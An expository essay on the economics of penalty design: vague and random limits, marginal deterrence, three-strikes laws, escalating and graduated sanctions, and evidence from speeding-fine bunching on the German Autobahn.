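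Vague laws blur a jump in the penalty in the same way. Raskolnikov observes that even a fixed fine carries a higher expected penalty for more aggressive conduct, because courts are more likely to find it illegal. US tax law has a rough equivalent of the radar tolerance. A taxpayer whose position loses in court pays no penalty if the position had "substantial authority", which lawyers generally take to mean at least a 40% chance of success. This protects people who misjudge an unclear rule, but it also protects those who thought they would probably lose.

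### Making the limit uncertain on purpose

Legislators may also leave a limit vague deliberately. Jelnov and Klunover (2021), in *Speed limits*, consider a regulator who can detect every violation but whose fixed fine is too small to make everyone obey a strict limit. The regulator wants to minimize the activity but doesn't know how much each person values it. They prove that, under certain conditions, the regulator does best to choose randomly between two limits and announce the probabilities in advance.

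For example, suppose the activity can range from 0 to 100 and the fine is 50 dollars. To 60% of people, level y is worth 10√y dollars, and to the other 40% it is worth twice as much. The strictest limit that the first group will obey is 25. The second group ignores that limit and goes to 100, so the average is 55. The strictest limit that everyone will obey is 56.25. If the regulator instead sets the limit at 36 with a probability of 60% and at 81 otherwise, the first group stops at 36 and the second at 81, which gives an average of 54. (Like Polinsky and Shavell, this assumes that people who are indifferent choose the lower level.)

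The gain from a random limit is small and depends on the conditions. Jelnov and Klunover's numerical example, in which each extra unit is worth as much as the last, contains an error. It gives 70 as the strictest limit that the high-value group will obey, but their formula gives 58.3. A fixed limit of 58.3 holds everyone to that level, which is lower than the average of 63.5 under their random limit.

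The regulator can get the same benefit without uncertainty. In the example with the square roots, someone between 36 and 81 has a 60% chance of paying 50 dollars, so he faces an expected fine of 30 dollars. A stepped penalty of 30 dollars above 36 and 50 dollars above 81 gives everyone the same incentives. Jelnov and Klunover acknowledge that a regulator could use two fines this way, but think a single fine is often more practical because changing the size of fines may require legislation.

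## Deterring worse violations by those who already break the rule

Some people will exceed a limit whatever the penalty schedule, because their gain is larger than any penalty the enforcer can impose. The schedule can still affect how far they exceed it. A flat penalty gives them no reason to stop at a small violation, which is why the driver facing the flat fine of 90 dollars still drove at 75.

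Marginal deterrence is the incentive for someone who will break a rule anyway to choose the less harmful violation. The term comes from Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970, reprinted 1974), which argues that if the penalty for both minor assault and murder is execution, an assailant has no reason to stop short of murder. Similarly, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000.

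The idea is much older. Beccaria warned that if two crimes of unequal harm carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from the worse one when it brings a greater advantage. Bentham made it a rule that the punishment for the greater of two offences must be enough to make a person prefer the lesser. He also pointed out that if ten blows bring the same punishment as five, the last five go unpunished.

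Stigler was replying to Becker, whose model limits punishment partly by counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler doubted that society places any positive value on what someone gains from murder, rape or arson. He thought marginal deterrence gave a better reason not to punish every offence as severely as possible. Expected penalties should rise with the expected gain, so that a larger offence never brings a larger net gain. In the notation used so far, an agent prefers a small violation x₁ to a larger one x₂ if

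q(x₂) · p(x₂) − q(x₁) · p(x₁) > g(x₂) − g(x₁).

The left side is the increase in the expected penalty, and the right side is the increase in the gain. If the penalty is flat and both violations are equally likely to be detected, the left side is zero, so any additional gain is enough to make the agent commit the worse violation.

### The gap between two penalties

Suppose detection is certain and the largest possible sanction is $50. An offender can gain $30 from a minor act that does $20 of harm, or $60 from a major act that does $200 of harm.

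| Penalty, minor act | Penalty, major act | Net gain, minor | Net gain, major | Offender's choice | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | −20 | 10 | Major | 200 |
| 25 | 50 | 5 | 10 | Major | 200 |
| 15 | 50 | 15 | 10 | Minor | 20 |

No penalty schedule can make this offender obey, because the major act always leaves him at least 10 dollars after the penalty. The flat penalty of 50 dollars makes only the minor act unprofitable, so he commits the major one. If the minor penalty is lowered to 15 dollars and the major penalty stays at 50, he prefers the minor act, and the harm falls by 180 dollars. Before penalties, the major act brings him 30 dollars more than the minor one, so he switches only if the minor penalty is more than 30 dollars below the major one, which here means below 20 dollars.

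Stigler noted that doubling or halving a whole schedule can upset marginal deterrence. If the police in this example start catching only half of all offenders, the expected penalties fall from $15 and $50 to $7.50 and $25. The gap shrinks from $35 to $17.50, and the offender goes back to the major act.

Lowering the penalty for the minor act also leads some people to commit it who would otherwise have obeyed. Suppose a second person would gain 40 dollars from the minor act and has no opportunity to commit the major one. He obeys when the penalty is 50 dollars, but when it is 15 he commits the minor act for a net gain of 25 dollars. With one person of each kind, total harm still falls from 200 dollars to 40. Total harm rises if there are more than nine people like him for every one like the first offender.

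If the aim is complete deterrence, the second person counts against the lower penalty because he is a new violator. Under optimal deterrence, his violation is an improvement, because his gain of 40 dollars exceeds the harm of 20. The lower penalty's drawback by that standard is that it fails to deter people who gain between 15 and 20 dollars from the minor act. A minor penalty of 19 dollars would deter most of them and still steer the first offender away from the major act.

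If the enforcer could impose a penalty of 61 dollars, a flat penalty of that size would keep both people within the rule, and there would be no trade-off. Marginal deterrence can therefore weaken the case for a high flat penalty only when some people will offend anyway.

### The best schedule when gains vary

Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, worked out the best schedule for a whole population. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2019), in *Marginal deterrence at work*, describe the model's assumptions:

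- People choose among acts of varying severity. More severe acts do more harm and bring everyone a larger gain.
- People differ in how much they gain, and those who gain more from any given act also gain more from making it slightly worse.
- The regulator doesn't know what any individual would gain.
- The regulator chooses a penalty for each act, up to a maximum, and a single rate of detection that applies to all acts.
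- The aim is to maximise people's gains minus the harm they do and the cost of enforcement.

The marginal penalty is the increase in the expected penalty for a slightly worse violation, and the marginal harm is the increase in harm. Optimal deterrence would normally make the two equal, as with the fine of $4 for each mile per hour when each mile per hour does $4 of harm. Mookherjee and Png found that the marginal penalty should be lower than the marginal harm for less harmful acts.

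This is because the expected penalty for the worst act cannot exceed the detection rate times the maximum penalty. Each dollar added to the expected penalty for minor acts therefore shrinks the largest possible gap between the expected penalties for minor and major acts by a dollar, unless the regulator pays for more detection.

A small cut in the marginal penalty, though, costs society very little. If the fine falls from $4 to $3.90 per mile per hour, the driver goes 12.2 over the limit instead of 12, and his gain minus the harm falls by one cent, because the extra speed is worth almost as much to him as the harm it does. But his expected fine for going 12 over falls by $1.20. The regulator can also take $1.20 off every larger fine without changing the gaps between them, and can then spend less on detection.

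Mookherjee and Png also concluded that some very minor acts should be legal. This can help when the maximum penalty is too low to stop the driver. Suppose the police can fine him at most $90. Driving at 75 then always leaves him at least $10, so he will choose a lower speed only if it leaves him more than that. No lower speed does under a flat fine of $90 or a graduated fine of $9 per mile per hour, capped at $90. But if the police allow speeds up to 56.1 and charge $90 above that, he can gain $10.70 by driving at 56.1 without a fine, so he stays within the new limit.

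Legalising the first 1.1 miles per hour over 55 thus cuts his excess from 20 to 1.1 miles per hour. But every driver who would have stayed at 55 to avoid the 90-dollar fine can now drive at 56.1 too.

For more harmful acts, the marginal penalty in the model may be above or below the marginal harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment.

### Catching worse offenders more often

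An enforcer can also create marginal deterrence without lowering any penalty. In the two-act example, suppose the police catch everyone who commits the major act but only 30% of those who commit the minor one. With a flat penalty of 50 dollars, the expected penalty is then 50 dollars for the major act and 15 for the minor one, as in the last row of the table. This costs less than catching every offender and fining minor offenders 15 dollars.

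*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) credits three 1992 papers, one by Mookherjee and Png themselves, with the objection that Becker's argument for maximum penalties still holds if the enforcer can see early signs of how serious an offence is. Stigler had already observed that the state tries harder to catch people who commit larger crimes. The 1994 model rules this out by assuming that every act is equally likely to be detected, which is more realistic for speed cameras than for murder investigations.

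Bond and Hagerty replied that the saving depends on being able to hire and dismiss investigators as needed. A tax office or police force has to set its staffing in advance. After that, investigating fewer minor offences saves nothing, and a sudden rise in offending makes each offender less likely to be caught.

Suppose two people can each gain 30 dollars from a minor act or 60 from a major one, and the police can investigate only one of them. The police see imperfect evidence of what each person did and investigate whoever looks worse. The largest penalty is now 100 dollars. These numbers are an illustration and satisfy the conditions of Bond and Hagerty's model:

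| What the person does | What the other person does | Chance of investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Major act | Obeys | 80% |
| Minor act | Obeys | 70% |
| Major act | Minor act | 70% |
| The same act as the other | The same act | 50% |
| Minor act | Major act | 30% |

If both acts carry the penalty of 100 dollars, there are two stable outcomes. In the first, each person expects the other to obey, and both obey because the major act would bring in 60 dollars but carry an expected penalty of 80. In the second, which Bond and Hagerty call a crime wave, each expects the other to commit the major act. The expected penalty is then only 50 dollars, so both commit it and each keeps 10. Neither would gain by switching to the minor act, which would bring in 30 dollars and carry an expected penalty of 30.

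Cutting the penalty for the minor act to $65 ends the crime wave, even though nobody commits the minor act in the end. One person first switches to the minor act, because he now expects to pay $19.50 and keep $10.50. The police then become more likely to investigate the other person, whose expected penalty for the major act rises to $70, so he does best to obey. Once he obeys, the first person's expected penalty for the minor act rises to $45.50, so he obeys too.

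Bond and Hagerty proved that in a crime wave, lowering the penalty for moderate crime by the right amount always reduces crime. If people instead settle on the outcome with less crime, lowering that penalty often does more harm than good, and the maximum penalty for moderate crime can be best. It is always best when the police have sufficiently poor evidence about who did what. In the example, two people who both obey gain nothing from leniency, and cutting the minor penalty below about 43 dollars would make the minor act profitable even for someone whose neighbour obeys. The choice between the schedules therefore depends partly on which outcome the enforcer expects.

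Bond and Hagerty found conditions under which adding investigators makes severe crime more likely, though it also makes full compliance more likely. The extra investigators raise the risk for moderate offenders more than for severe ones, so moving up to the severe crime adds less risk than before.

### Why the best penalty may jump

Marginal deterrence requires penalties to rise with harm, but they need not rise smoothly. *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen, 1995) gives an example in which a tiny increase in the harm of a crime calls for a penalty almost seven times as high.

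His reason is that courts sometimes convict innocent people. Heavier penalties make these mistakes worse, and courts can reduce the mistakes only by spending more on care. Society wants to minimise the number of crimes multiplied by the total cost of each one, which consists of the harm, the cost of false convictions and the cost of care.

In the example, a small penalty deters many casual offenders, a moderate one deters few others, and a high one deters almost everyone. The best penalty is therefore either low or high:

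| Harm per crime | Best low penalty | Social cost | Best high penalty | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.20 | 2,096 | 21.90 | 2,121 |
| 16 | 3.29 | 2,162 | 21.91 | 2,125 |

When the harm rises from 15 to 16, the best penalty jumps from 3.20 to 21.91. The number of crimes falls from about 66 to 4, but total social cost hardly changes because the drop in crime offsets the greater cost of each mistaken conviction.

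Rasmusen's model treats each crime separately, so nobody in it chooses between a crime with a harm of 15 and one with a harm of 16. He thought the best penalties would probably still jump if people could make that choice, because marginal deterrence is a reason to make a schedule steeper. He advised judges to hesitate before striking down a law merely because similar offences carry very different penalties. However, the jumps depend on the shape of the deterrence curve. If raising moderate penalties steadily deterred more offenders, the best penalty could rise smoothly.

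### Three-strikes laws

Between 1993 and 1995, 24 US states passed "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on some people with earlier felony convictions. Under California's law, the harshest, any felony after two strikes brought at least 25 years to life, whether or not it was violent. The penalty rises with the number of convictions, but for someone with two strikes it depends little on how serious the next crime is. The theory predicts that fewer of these people will offend, and that those who do will commit worse crimes.

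Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb*, tested both predictions with the records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego from 1990 to 1999. Only certain felonies, including burglary but not theft, could start the count of strikes, so someone who had committed a burglary and then a theft had two strikes, while someone who had committed them in the opposite order had one. She compared the difference between these two groups before the law took effect with the difference afterward.

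The law reduced the chance of reoffending within two years by 9 percentage points (18%) for people facing a second strike and by 14 points (28%) for those facing a third. But among people facing a third strike who did reoffend, the chance that the new crime was violent rose by about 9 points. Robbery and rape made up a larger share of their crimes, and burglary and theft a smaller one.

Violent crime's share could have risen without anyone switching to a worse crime, if the law mainly deterred non-violent offenders. Iyengar acknowledged that she could not fully separate this explanation from switching. She attributed about three quarters of the fall in crime to non-violent offenders, which fits the explanation without switching. She also found that more rapes and assaults happened during burglaries or thefts under the law, which supports switching. On either explanation, the flat penalty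 deterred violent crime less than non-violent crime.

California's three-strikes law still reduced violent crime overall. Iyengar estimated that lower participation in crime prevented 148,000 non-violent and 74,000 violent crimes a year, while the shift towards violence added 21,000 violent ones. The loss of marginal deterrence offset less than a third of the reduction in violent crime within California. Some of the crime moved to other states, where she estimated that offenders who left California committed 50,000 crimes.

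Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok reached a different result in 2007. According to Iyengar, they found that the law mainly deterred violent offending among people who had two strikes or were facing a second. She doubted their comparison of people convicted of one strikeable offence with people convicted of two, because the law may have changed how readily juries convicted. Jury trials became almost 10% more common after it passed. But if Helland and Tabarrok were right, the flat penalty did not push offenders towards violence.

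### Murders under three-strikes laws

A robber who already faces life in prison may have a reason to kill a witness. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, looked for evidence of such killings in data from all 50 states for 1970 to 1998. They compared changes in murder rates in states with and without three-strikes laws, controlling for age structure, employment, income and prison population.

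They found that the laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run, or about 1,400 additional deaths a year, and 23–29% more in the long run. Only a small share of robbers would have to become killers to produce an effect this large, because homicides were only about 0.6% as common as other violent crimes. One extra killing for every thousand violent crimes would raise the homicide rate by roughly 17%.

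Marvell and Moody discuss Steven Shavell's objection that killing a witness can increase the risk of capture because police investigate murder more thoroughly. In 1997, police solved about 66% of reported murders and 26% of reported robberies. This makes murder a bad choice for most robbers. Marvell and Moody replied that it could still benefit a robber in the few cases where a surviving witness would almost certainly lead to a conviction.

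Their statistical evidence has other weaknesses. Homicide rates were already rising faster in the states that later passed the laws, by 3.2% from 1992 to 1993 compared with 0.9% elsewhere. Marvell and Moody adjusted for such trends and found that the gap widened sharply when the laws took effect. Other violent crimes did not rise similarly, so a general crime trend is a less likely explanation. The comparison also depends partly on New York, which had no three-strikes law and whose homicides fell by 62% between 1993 and 1998. Without New York, the estimated short-run increase drops to 7–8%.

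The differences between states fit the theory less well. California and Georgia had the most severe laws but the smallest estimated increases in killings, close to zero in California. By mid-1998, California had sentenced 4,468 people under its law, while most other states had hardly used theirs. If fear of a third strike caused the killings, the effect should have been largest where a third-strike sentence was most likely. Marvell and Moody suggest that deterrence and imprisonment prevented enough other murders in California to hide the increase, and that offenders elsewhere may have overestimated their risk. Both explanations are possible, but Marvell and Moody did not test either with their data. Iyengar found that murder became a smaller share of reoffenders' crimes in California, and she attributed this to the death penalty, which kept the punishment for premeditated murder above that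 for other felonies.

Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis reported a similar rise in homicides across 188 large cities in *Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy* (2002). ScienceBlog's *Criminology & Public Policy Study* gives their estimates as 13–14% in the short run and 16–24% in the long run. Their study covers the same laws over much the same years, so it confirms that homicide rates diverged but provides little independent evidence that the laws were the cause.

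### Sentences across US states

Crinò and colleagues asked whether lawmakers set the penalties that are optimal in Mookherjee and Png's model. They combined a 2004 survey of US prisoners, whose crimes dated from 1953 to 2003, with an official ranking of crimes by severity. The average sentence for first-degree murder was 30 times as long as the average for attempted trespass against property, the least serious offence.

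The model predicts longer sentences where the maximum penalty is higher and where detection is cheaper. Crinò and colleagues used whether a state had the death penalty as a measure of the maximum penalty, and police wages as one measure of the cost of detection. Sentences for the same type of crime were at least 19% longer in states with the death penalty, or about 2.4 years for the average prisoner. When police wages were one standard deviation lower, sentences were about 8% longer. Both relationships were stronger for more severe crimes, so sentences rose more steeply with severity in states with the death penalty or lower police wages.

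These are correlations between policies that lawmakers choose together, and Crinò and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other. A state whose voters favour harsh punishment might have both the death penalty and long sentences even if its lawmakers never considered marginal deterrence. The results also concern the people who set penalties, not the offenders who respond to them. The 2017 version of *Marginal Deterrence at Work* reports more direct evidence about offenders, whose crimes were less severe where sentences rose more steeply with severity. Marginal deterrence would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if states with less violent crime found it easier to reserve long sentences for the worst offenders.

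## Penalties that rise with each repeated violation

Three-strikes laws increase a person's sentence because of their earlier crimes, even if the latest crime is no worse. Many other laws do the same more mildly. Dana (2001) notes in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* that US workplace-safety law allows up to ten times the base penalty for repeat offences, and the Clean Water Act allows double. People often call these escalating penalties "graduated sanctions". The opposite policy is one-strike exclusion, which permanently bars someone from an activity after a single violation.

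### Why escalation is hard to justify

If every violation costs 101 dollars, a driver who gains 100 dollars by speeding obeys the limit on every trip. Raising the fine for a second violation would not deter him further, because he never commits a first, and cutting the first fine below 100 dollars would make one violation profitable. The theory of optimal deterrence gives no reason to escalate either, because the tenth violation does as much harm as the first. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, remarks that repeat crimes in the standard model are no different from repeat purchases of a product.

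Some versions of the model favour penalties that fall with each repeated offence, a result Miceli credits to Emons and to Burnovski and Safra. A limit on what offenders can pay helps to explain it. Suppose a driver speeds on two trips, and cameras have a 10% chance of catching him on each. He pays the first-offence fine if he is caught at least once (a 19% chance), but the second-offence fine only if he is caught twice (a 1% chance). Moving a dollar from the second fine to the first therefore raises his expected penalty by 18 cents.

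Miceli argues that rising penalties can be justified when no penalty would deter some people. Suppose 100 drivers each make two trips. A penalty would deter 60 from speeding, but nothing would deter the other 40. Each violation does 20 dollars of harm, and each penalty costs the state 50 dollars to impose. If the state penalises every violation, 40 drivers speed twice, at a total cost of 5,600 dollars. If it only warns first offenders, all 100 speed on the first trip and 40 on the second, but the total cost falls to 4,800 dollars because the state imposes half as many penalties.

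However, never penalising anyone would cost only 4,000 dollars in this example. Miceli leaves that option out because it deters nobody. In his model, the cost of warning first is always halfway between the costs of penalising every violation and penalising none, so it can never be the cheapest of the three. The argument supports escalation only if the state has already ruled out never penalising anyone.

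### First violations may be accidents

Stigler suggested a better reason, that a first offence may be an accident. Rubinstein (1979) modelled this in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*. A taxpayer who leaves out some income may have forgotten it, and a court cannot tell whether he did. Punishing every omission hurts honest people, but accepting every excuse leads people to leave out income on purpose.

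Someone who files a return every year builds up a record, and the record gives the court more evidence. Let a be the rate at which the offence happens by accident. Rubinstein's court punishes an offence only if the share of earlier periods with an offence exceeds

a + √(2k · a(1 − a) · ln(ln t) / t),

where t is the number of periods so far and k is any number above 1. The second term is an allowance for bad luck, and it shrinks as the record grows. If a driver speeds by accident on 2% of his trips and k is 1.01, the threshold is about 4.5% after 100 trips and 2.3% after 10,000.

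Rubinstein proved that someone who never offends deliberately will almost surely be punished only a finite number of times, and that offending deliberately cannot raise his long-run average utility. For this to hold, the allowance above the expected rate of accidental offences has to shrink at the right speed. If it stayed fixed at one percentage point, a driver could deliberately speed on an extra half a percent of his trips for ever and almost surely pay only finitely many fines. An innocent driver would go on paying fines for ever if there were no allowance.

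The proof assumes that people care only about their average utility over an infinite future, so no finite number of violations matters to them. A real driver might make only 100 trips. He should expect two accidents, but the court would tolerate four violations, so he could speed deliberately about twice without a fine. The court also has to know the accident rate.

### Records can identify persistent offenders

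A record of past offenses also helps to separate people who offend habitually from those who rarely do. Miceli attributes this justification for escalating fines to Polinsky and Rubinfeld, who proposed in 1991 that such fines could do more to deter people with a strong tendency to offend.

Suppose one driver in ten speeds on every trip and gets a ticket on 20% of them, while the others try to obey the limit but still get a ticket on 2% of their trips. After one ticket, the chance that a driver is a habitual speeder is about 53%. After tickets on two trips in a row it is 92%, and after three it is 99%. A heavy penalty for a first ticket would fall on almost as many careful drivers as habitual speeders, while one reserved for three tickets in a row would hardly ever fall on a careful driver.

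Dana adds that a first conviction for securities fraud damages someone's reputation far more than a fourth, so the legal penalty may have to rise to keep the total penalty constant. If the embarrassment of a driver's first ticket is as bad for him as losing 60 dollars, and that of his second is as bad as losing 10, fines of 41 and 91 dollars both bring the total to 101. Dana also thinks people learn from escalation, especially from civil to criminal penalties, that an act is morally wrong, and that some of them then obey without any threat.

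### Repeat offenders may be easier to catch

Dana's main argument is that penalties should fall with repeated violations. Authorities watch people with a record more closely, and a new offence may lead investigators to old ones, so repeat offenders are more likely to be caught. The optimal penalty is the harm divided by the probability of detection, so it should fall as detection becomes more likely. If a discharge of waste does 100 dollars of harm and inspectors catch 10% of first offenders, the first penalty should be 1,000 dollars. If they catch 25% of firms with a record, the next penalty should be 400 dollars.

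Psychology may strengthen this argument. Dana says that people tend to be too optimistic about escaping detection until they are caught, and that a recent punishment then makes the risk vivid. This again suggests a larger penalty for the first offence than for the second.

Dana thinks the case for falling penalties is strongest for environmental, safety and labour rules, where violations often stay hidden unless an inspector looks for them, and weakest for crimes such as assault and murder. Other economists in Miceli's survey point out that offenders can also learn from experience how to avoid detection. Whether penalties should rise or fall on these grounds depends on whether the offender or the enforcer learns more from a first offence.

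### One strike or three

Permanent exclusion is a severe penalty for anyone who values the activity, and it costs little to impose. Its main drawback is what it does to people who obey when monitoring makes mistakes. Suppose a delivery company tracks its drivers' speeds and dismisses anyone whom the tracker reports for speeding. If the tracker wrongly reports a law-abiding driver in 2% of weeks, he keeps his job for an average of

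1/0.02 = 50 weeks.

If the company fires an employee only after three reports, he keeps his job for 150 weeks on average. His chance of losing the job within the first 50 weeks falls from 64% to about 8%.

The extra strikes also help a driver who speeds deliberately. If the tracker reports him in 20% of weeks, he lasts 5 weeks on average under the one-strike rule and 15 under the three-strike rule. A more calculating driver can speed until he has two strikes and then obey the limit.

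Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much he values still having the job in the distant future. Suppose the job is worth 100 dollars a week more to him than his next best option, but each week he has a 5% chance of leaving for some other reason. The table shows how much he must gain from a week of speeding for it to be worth the risk, if he plans to obey afterwards.

| Reports left before dismissal | Weekly gain needed to make speeding worthwhile |
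|---|---|
| 1 | $248 |
| 2 | $68 |
| 3 | $19 |

A driver who gains 100 dollars a week by speeding therefore obeys under the one-strike rule. Under the three-strike rule, he speeds until he has two reports, which takes ten weeks on average if he doesn't leave first, and then obeys. He loses little by using up the first strikes because he may leave the job before he needs them. If he never left for other reasons, each strike would be worth another 50 weeks in the job, and the extra strikes would not weaken his incentive to obey.

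False reports weaken the one-strike rule too, because a driver who expects to be fired by mistake has less to lose by speeding. If the tracker never reported innocent drivers, he would speed only if he gained more than 380 dollars a week from it, compared with 248 dollars when false reports occur. A company could protect innocent drivers further by letting strikes expire, but drivers could then use up each new allowance slowly and deliberately, as Rubinstein found under a fixed allowance.

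### When repetition and seriousness conflict

Escalation can also undo marginal deterrence. Basili and Nicita, in *Marginal Deterrence and Escalating Penalties*, give an example with five offences of increasing seriousness. The fines for a first offence run from 20 euros for the least serious to 100 for the most serious, in steps of 20, and each repetition of the same offence adds another 20. Someone who has committed the second most serious offence once would pay 100 euros to repeat it. Committing the most serious offence for the first time also costs 100 euros and brings him more, so he commits that one instead.

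Suppose the most serious offence earns an offender 15 euros more than the one below it, but the fine is 100 euros instead of 80. He chooses the lesser offence the first time because the extra fine is larger than the extra gain. For him to choose it again, the fine for repeating it must stay below 85 euros, so it can rise by less than 5 euros.

In Basili and Nicita's example, the conflict would disappear if an earlier offence of any type raised the fine, although they believe it would remain. If having any record added 20 euros to every fine, a repeat offender would pay 100 euros for one offence and 120 euros for the other, so the gap of 20 euros would remain. The conflict would return only if the state could not charge more than 100 euros.

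Their own solution is to base fines on seriousness and deal with repetition through demerit points, which many countries use in traffic law. Connecticut introduced the first such system in 1957. More serious violations bring more points, and a driver who collects too many within a set period loses his licence. In some countries, drivers instead start with a stock of points and lose them with each violation. They can usually restore their record by taking a course.

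Under a points system, a driver with a clean record is penalised more for a serious violation than for a minor one. But suppose drivers lose their licence at 12 points and a driver already has 10. He will lose his licence whether he commits a violation worth 2 points or one worth 6, so if he is going to commit one anyway, only the difference in fines gives him a reason to choose the lesser.

### Graduated sanctions in shared resources

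The best-known evidence for graduated sanctions comes from communities that manage a shared resource, such as a fishery or an irrigation system. Each user gains by taking more, but overuse harms them all. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compiled hundreds of case studies of communities that had managed such resources successfully, and in 1990 she published a list of features they often shared. One was graduated sanctions, by which she meant penalties that depend on both the seriousness of the violation and the offender's record. A first small infraction might bring a small fine, while a large or repeated one might lead to banishment.

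Some communities arrived at features on Ostrom's list independently, which suggests that these features are useful. But a collection of successes doesn't show how often communities with the same sanctions failed. Later evidence is mixed, according to the review in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024). A study of South Korean fishing groups found that they needed graduated sanctions to manage mobile species but not stationary ones. Other research found that some communities managed without graduated sanctions when they had other institutions.

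Zosh and colleagues asked whether such sanctions would emerge in a simulation. Four selfish agents repeatedly chose how much to harvest, from 0 to 5 units. A harvest of 2 was best for the group, but without fines each agent learned to take 5. A simulated planner then searched for the fines, capped at 10, that made the group best off. These fines depended only on the size of the harvest, so the results apply to graduated penalties but not to penalties that escalate with repeat violations, which Zosh and colleagues left to future work.

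| Source of the fines | Fine for taking 3 | Fine for taking 4 | Fine for taking 5 | Lost welfare recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for rational agents | 0.75 | 1.49 | 2.22 | 15% |
| Planner, simple learners | 0.92 | 2.13 | 2.42 | 91% |
| Planner, learners who generalise | 0.99 | 1.70 | 10 | 92% |
| Voting by the agents | 2.92 | 1.75 | 5.53 | 81% |

The last column shows how much of the welfare lost to selfish harvesting the agents regained under each set of fines. The theoretical fines equal what an agent gains by exceeding 2 units, so they leave him indifferent between obeying and violating the limit. They deter a rational agent who obeys when indifferent, but agents who learn by trial and error get little guidance from them and keep trying harmful harvests. Fines about a quarter higher work much better.

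Something like a graduated sanction emerged only when the agents generalised, meaning that a bad experience with one harvest also put them off similar ones. Even then, the fines did not quite meet Zosh and colleagues' definition, which requires each increase to be larger than the last. Against simple learners, the planner did almost equally well with a flatter schedule.

When the community got the fines back, the planner set nearly the maximum fine for taking 4 or 5, because heavy fines no longer cost the group anything. It still set a fine of only 0.80 for taking 3, because a heavy fine there would have led agents who generalise from penalties to avoid taking 2, the intended harvest. Rational agents who know the limit would not make this mistake, so this argument for a small penalty near the limit applies only to agents who generalise.

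### Strict and graduated punishment among peers

In many communities, users punish each other. Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, simulated a population of 2,500 individuals who played in groups of four. Each decided how much to contribute to a common pool, which grew and was then shared equally. The group did best if everyone contributed, but each member gained by holding back. Members could then give up some of their own payoff to punish those who had contributed too little. Strict punishment was severe for anyone below a threshold and close to zero above it, while graduated punishment decreased gradually as contributions rose.

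Individuals with low scores were more likely to die, and the offspring of others, with slightly altered traits, took their places. After a million generations, strict punishment had produced more cooperation than graduated punishment among individuals who always played with their neighbours, but less among those who met random opponents. When punishment hardly depended on how much someone contributed, cooperation failed in both settings.

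Shimao and Nakamaru attribute the difference to who benefits from punishing. Strict punishment pushes neighbours to contribute more than the threshold, and the punisher benefits because he goes on living beside them. Against strangers, a strict punisher repeatedly uses the full amount of resources on punishing people he may never meet again, while a graduated punisher uses less on those who contribute nearly enough. An authority that collects fines cheaply does not face this problem, so the result has little bearing on speeding fines.

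The simulation result also doesn't fit Ostrom's cases well. People who share an irrigation system for generations deal with the same neighbours repeatedly, which is the setting where strict punishment did better in the simulation. The mismatch may arise because Shimao and Nakamaru, like Zosh and colleagues, did not let punishment depend on an offender's record. Neighbours who know each other's records can punish a first violation lightly and later ones more strictly.

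## Evidence on how people respond to fixed and stepped fines

Many countries fine speeding in steps, and speed cameras record how far each driver exceeds the limit. These records show how people behave, whereas simulated agents follow whatever learning rule their designers give them.

The driver from the earlier sections responded to a stepped fine by driving at the top of the cheapest band. Drivers who gain slightly more or less from speed would do the same, since one more mile per hour would cost each of them 40 dollars. The theory therefore predicts a cluster of drivers at or just below each step and very few just above it. Under a linear fine, drivers who value speed differently should spread out over a range of speeds, clustering only at the limit, where the slope of the fine jumps.

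Drivers care about the increase in the expected fine. If cameras catch one speeder in ten, the 40-dollar step costs the driver only 4 dollars on average, and he goes back to 75, as he would without any fine. If drivers don't cluster below a step, they may be unaware of it, or they may know about it but not expect a ticket.

### Steps on the Autobahn

Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017), in *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, looked for such clusters in Germany. Before setting a fine, the police round the measured speed down and subtract 3%. The fine then depends on which speed band the result falls in. A reform in February 2009 raised fines for anyone more than 20 km/h over the limit.

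| Excess speed in km/h | Fine before reform, euros | Fine after reform, euros |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11–15 | 20 | 20 |
| 16–20 | 30 | 30 |
| 21–25 | 63.50 | 93.50 |
| 26–30 | 73.50 | 103.50 |
| 31–40 | 98.50 | 143.50 |
| 41–50 | 123.50 | 183.50 |
| 51–60 | 173.50 | 263.50 |
| 61–70 | 298.50 | 463.50 |
| Over 70 | 398.50 | 623.50 |

The fine jumps to 10 euros at the speed limit, which makes it a zero-tolerance penalty on paper. Drivers also get penalty points for exceeding the limit by more than 20 km/h and a temporary driving ban for exceeding it by more than 40. In practice, the police usually ignored anyone less than 16 km/h over, because small fines hardly cover the cost of issuing a ticket.

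The main data are 154,970 tickets issued in 2005–2006 and from January 2009 to March 2010 on stretches of Autobahn with a 100 km/h limit. Tickets don't show how many drivers obeyed, so Traxler and colleagues added about 290,000 speed measurements from single-lane roads with the same limit. The authorities used these measurements only to monitor traffic.

To estimate the size of a cluster, Traxler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the number of tickets at each speed, leaving out the speeds at and just below the step. The curve estimates how many tickets there would have been at those speeds without the step. Drivers in the cluster would have gone faster without it, so the researchers raised the curve above the step until its total matched the actual number of tickets. They also corrected for the rounding rule, which creates a false cluster just below the step at 130 by turning measured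 speeds of both 133 and 134 into 129.

The extra tickets at the step 25 km/h over the limit equaled 36% of the average number that the curve predicted for a single speed in that range, and those at the step 30 km/h over equaled 42%. The estimate for the step at 20 km/h over was positive but imprecise, and there were no clusters at 40 or above. On the single-lane roads, the excess was 17% at the step 15 km/h over the limit. There was no cluster at the limit itself, and the number of drivers did not drop sharply just above a step on either kind of road.

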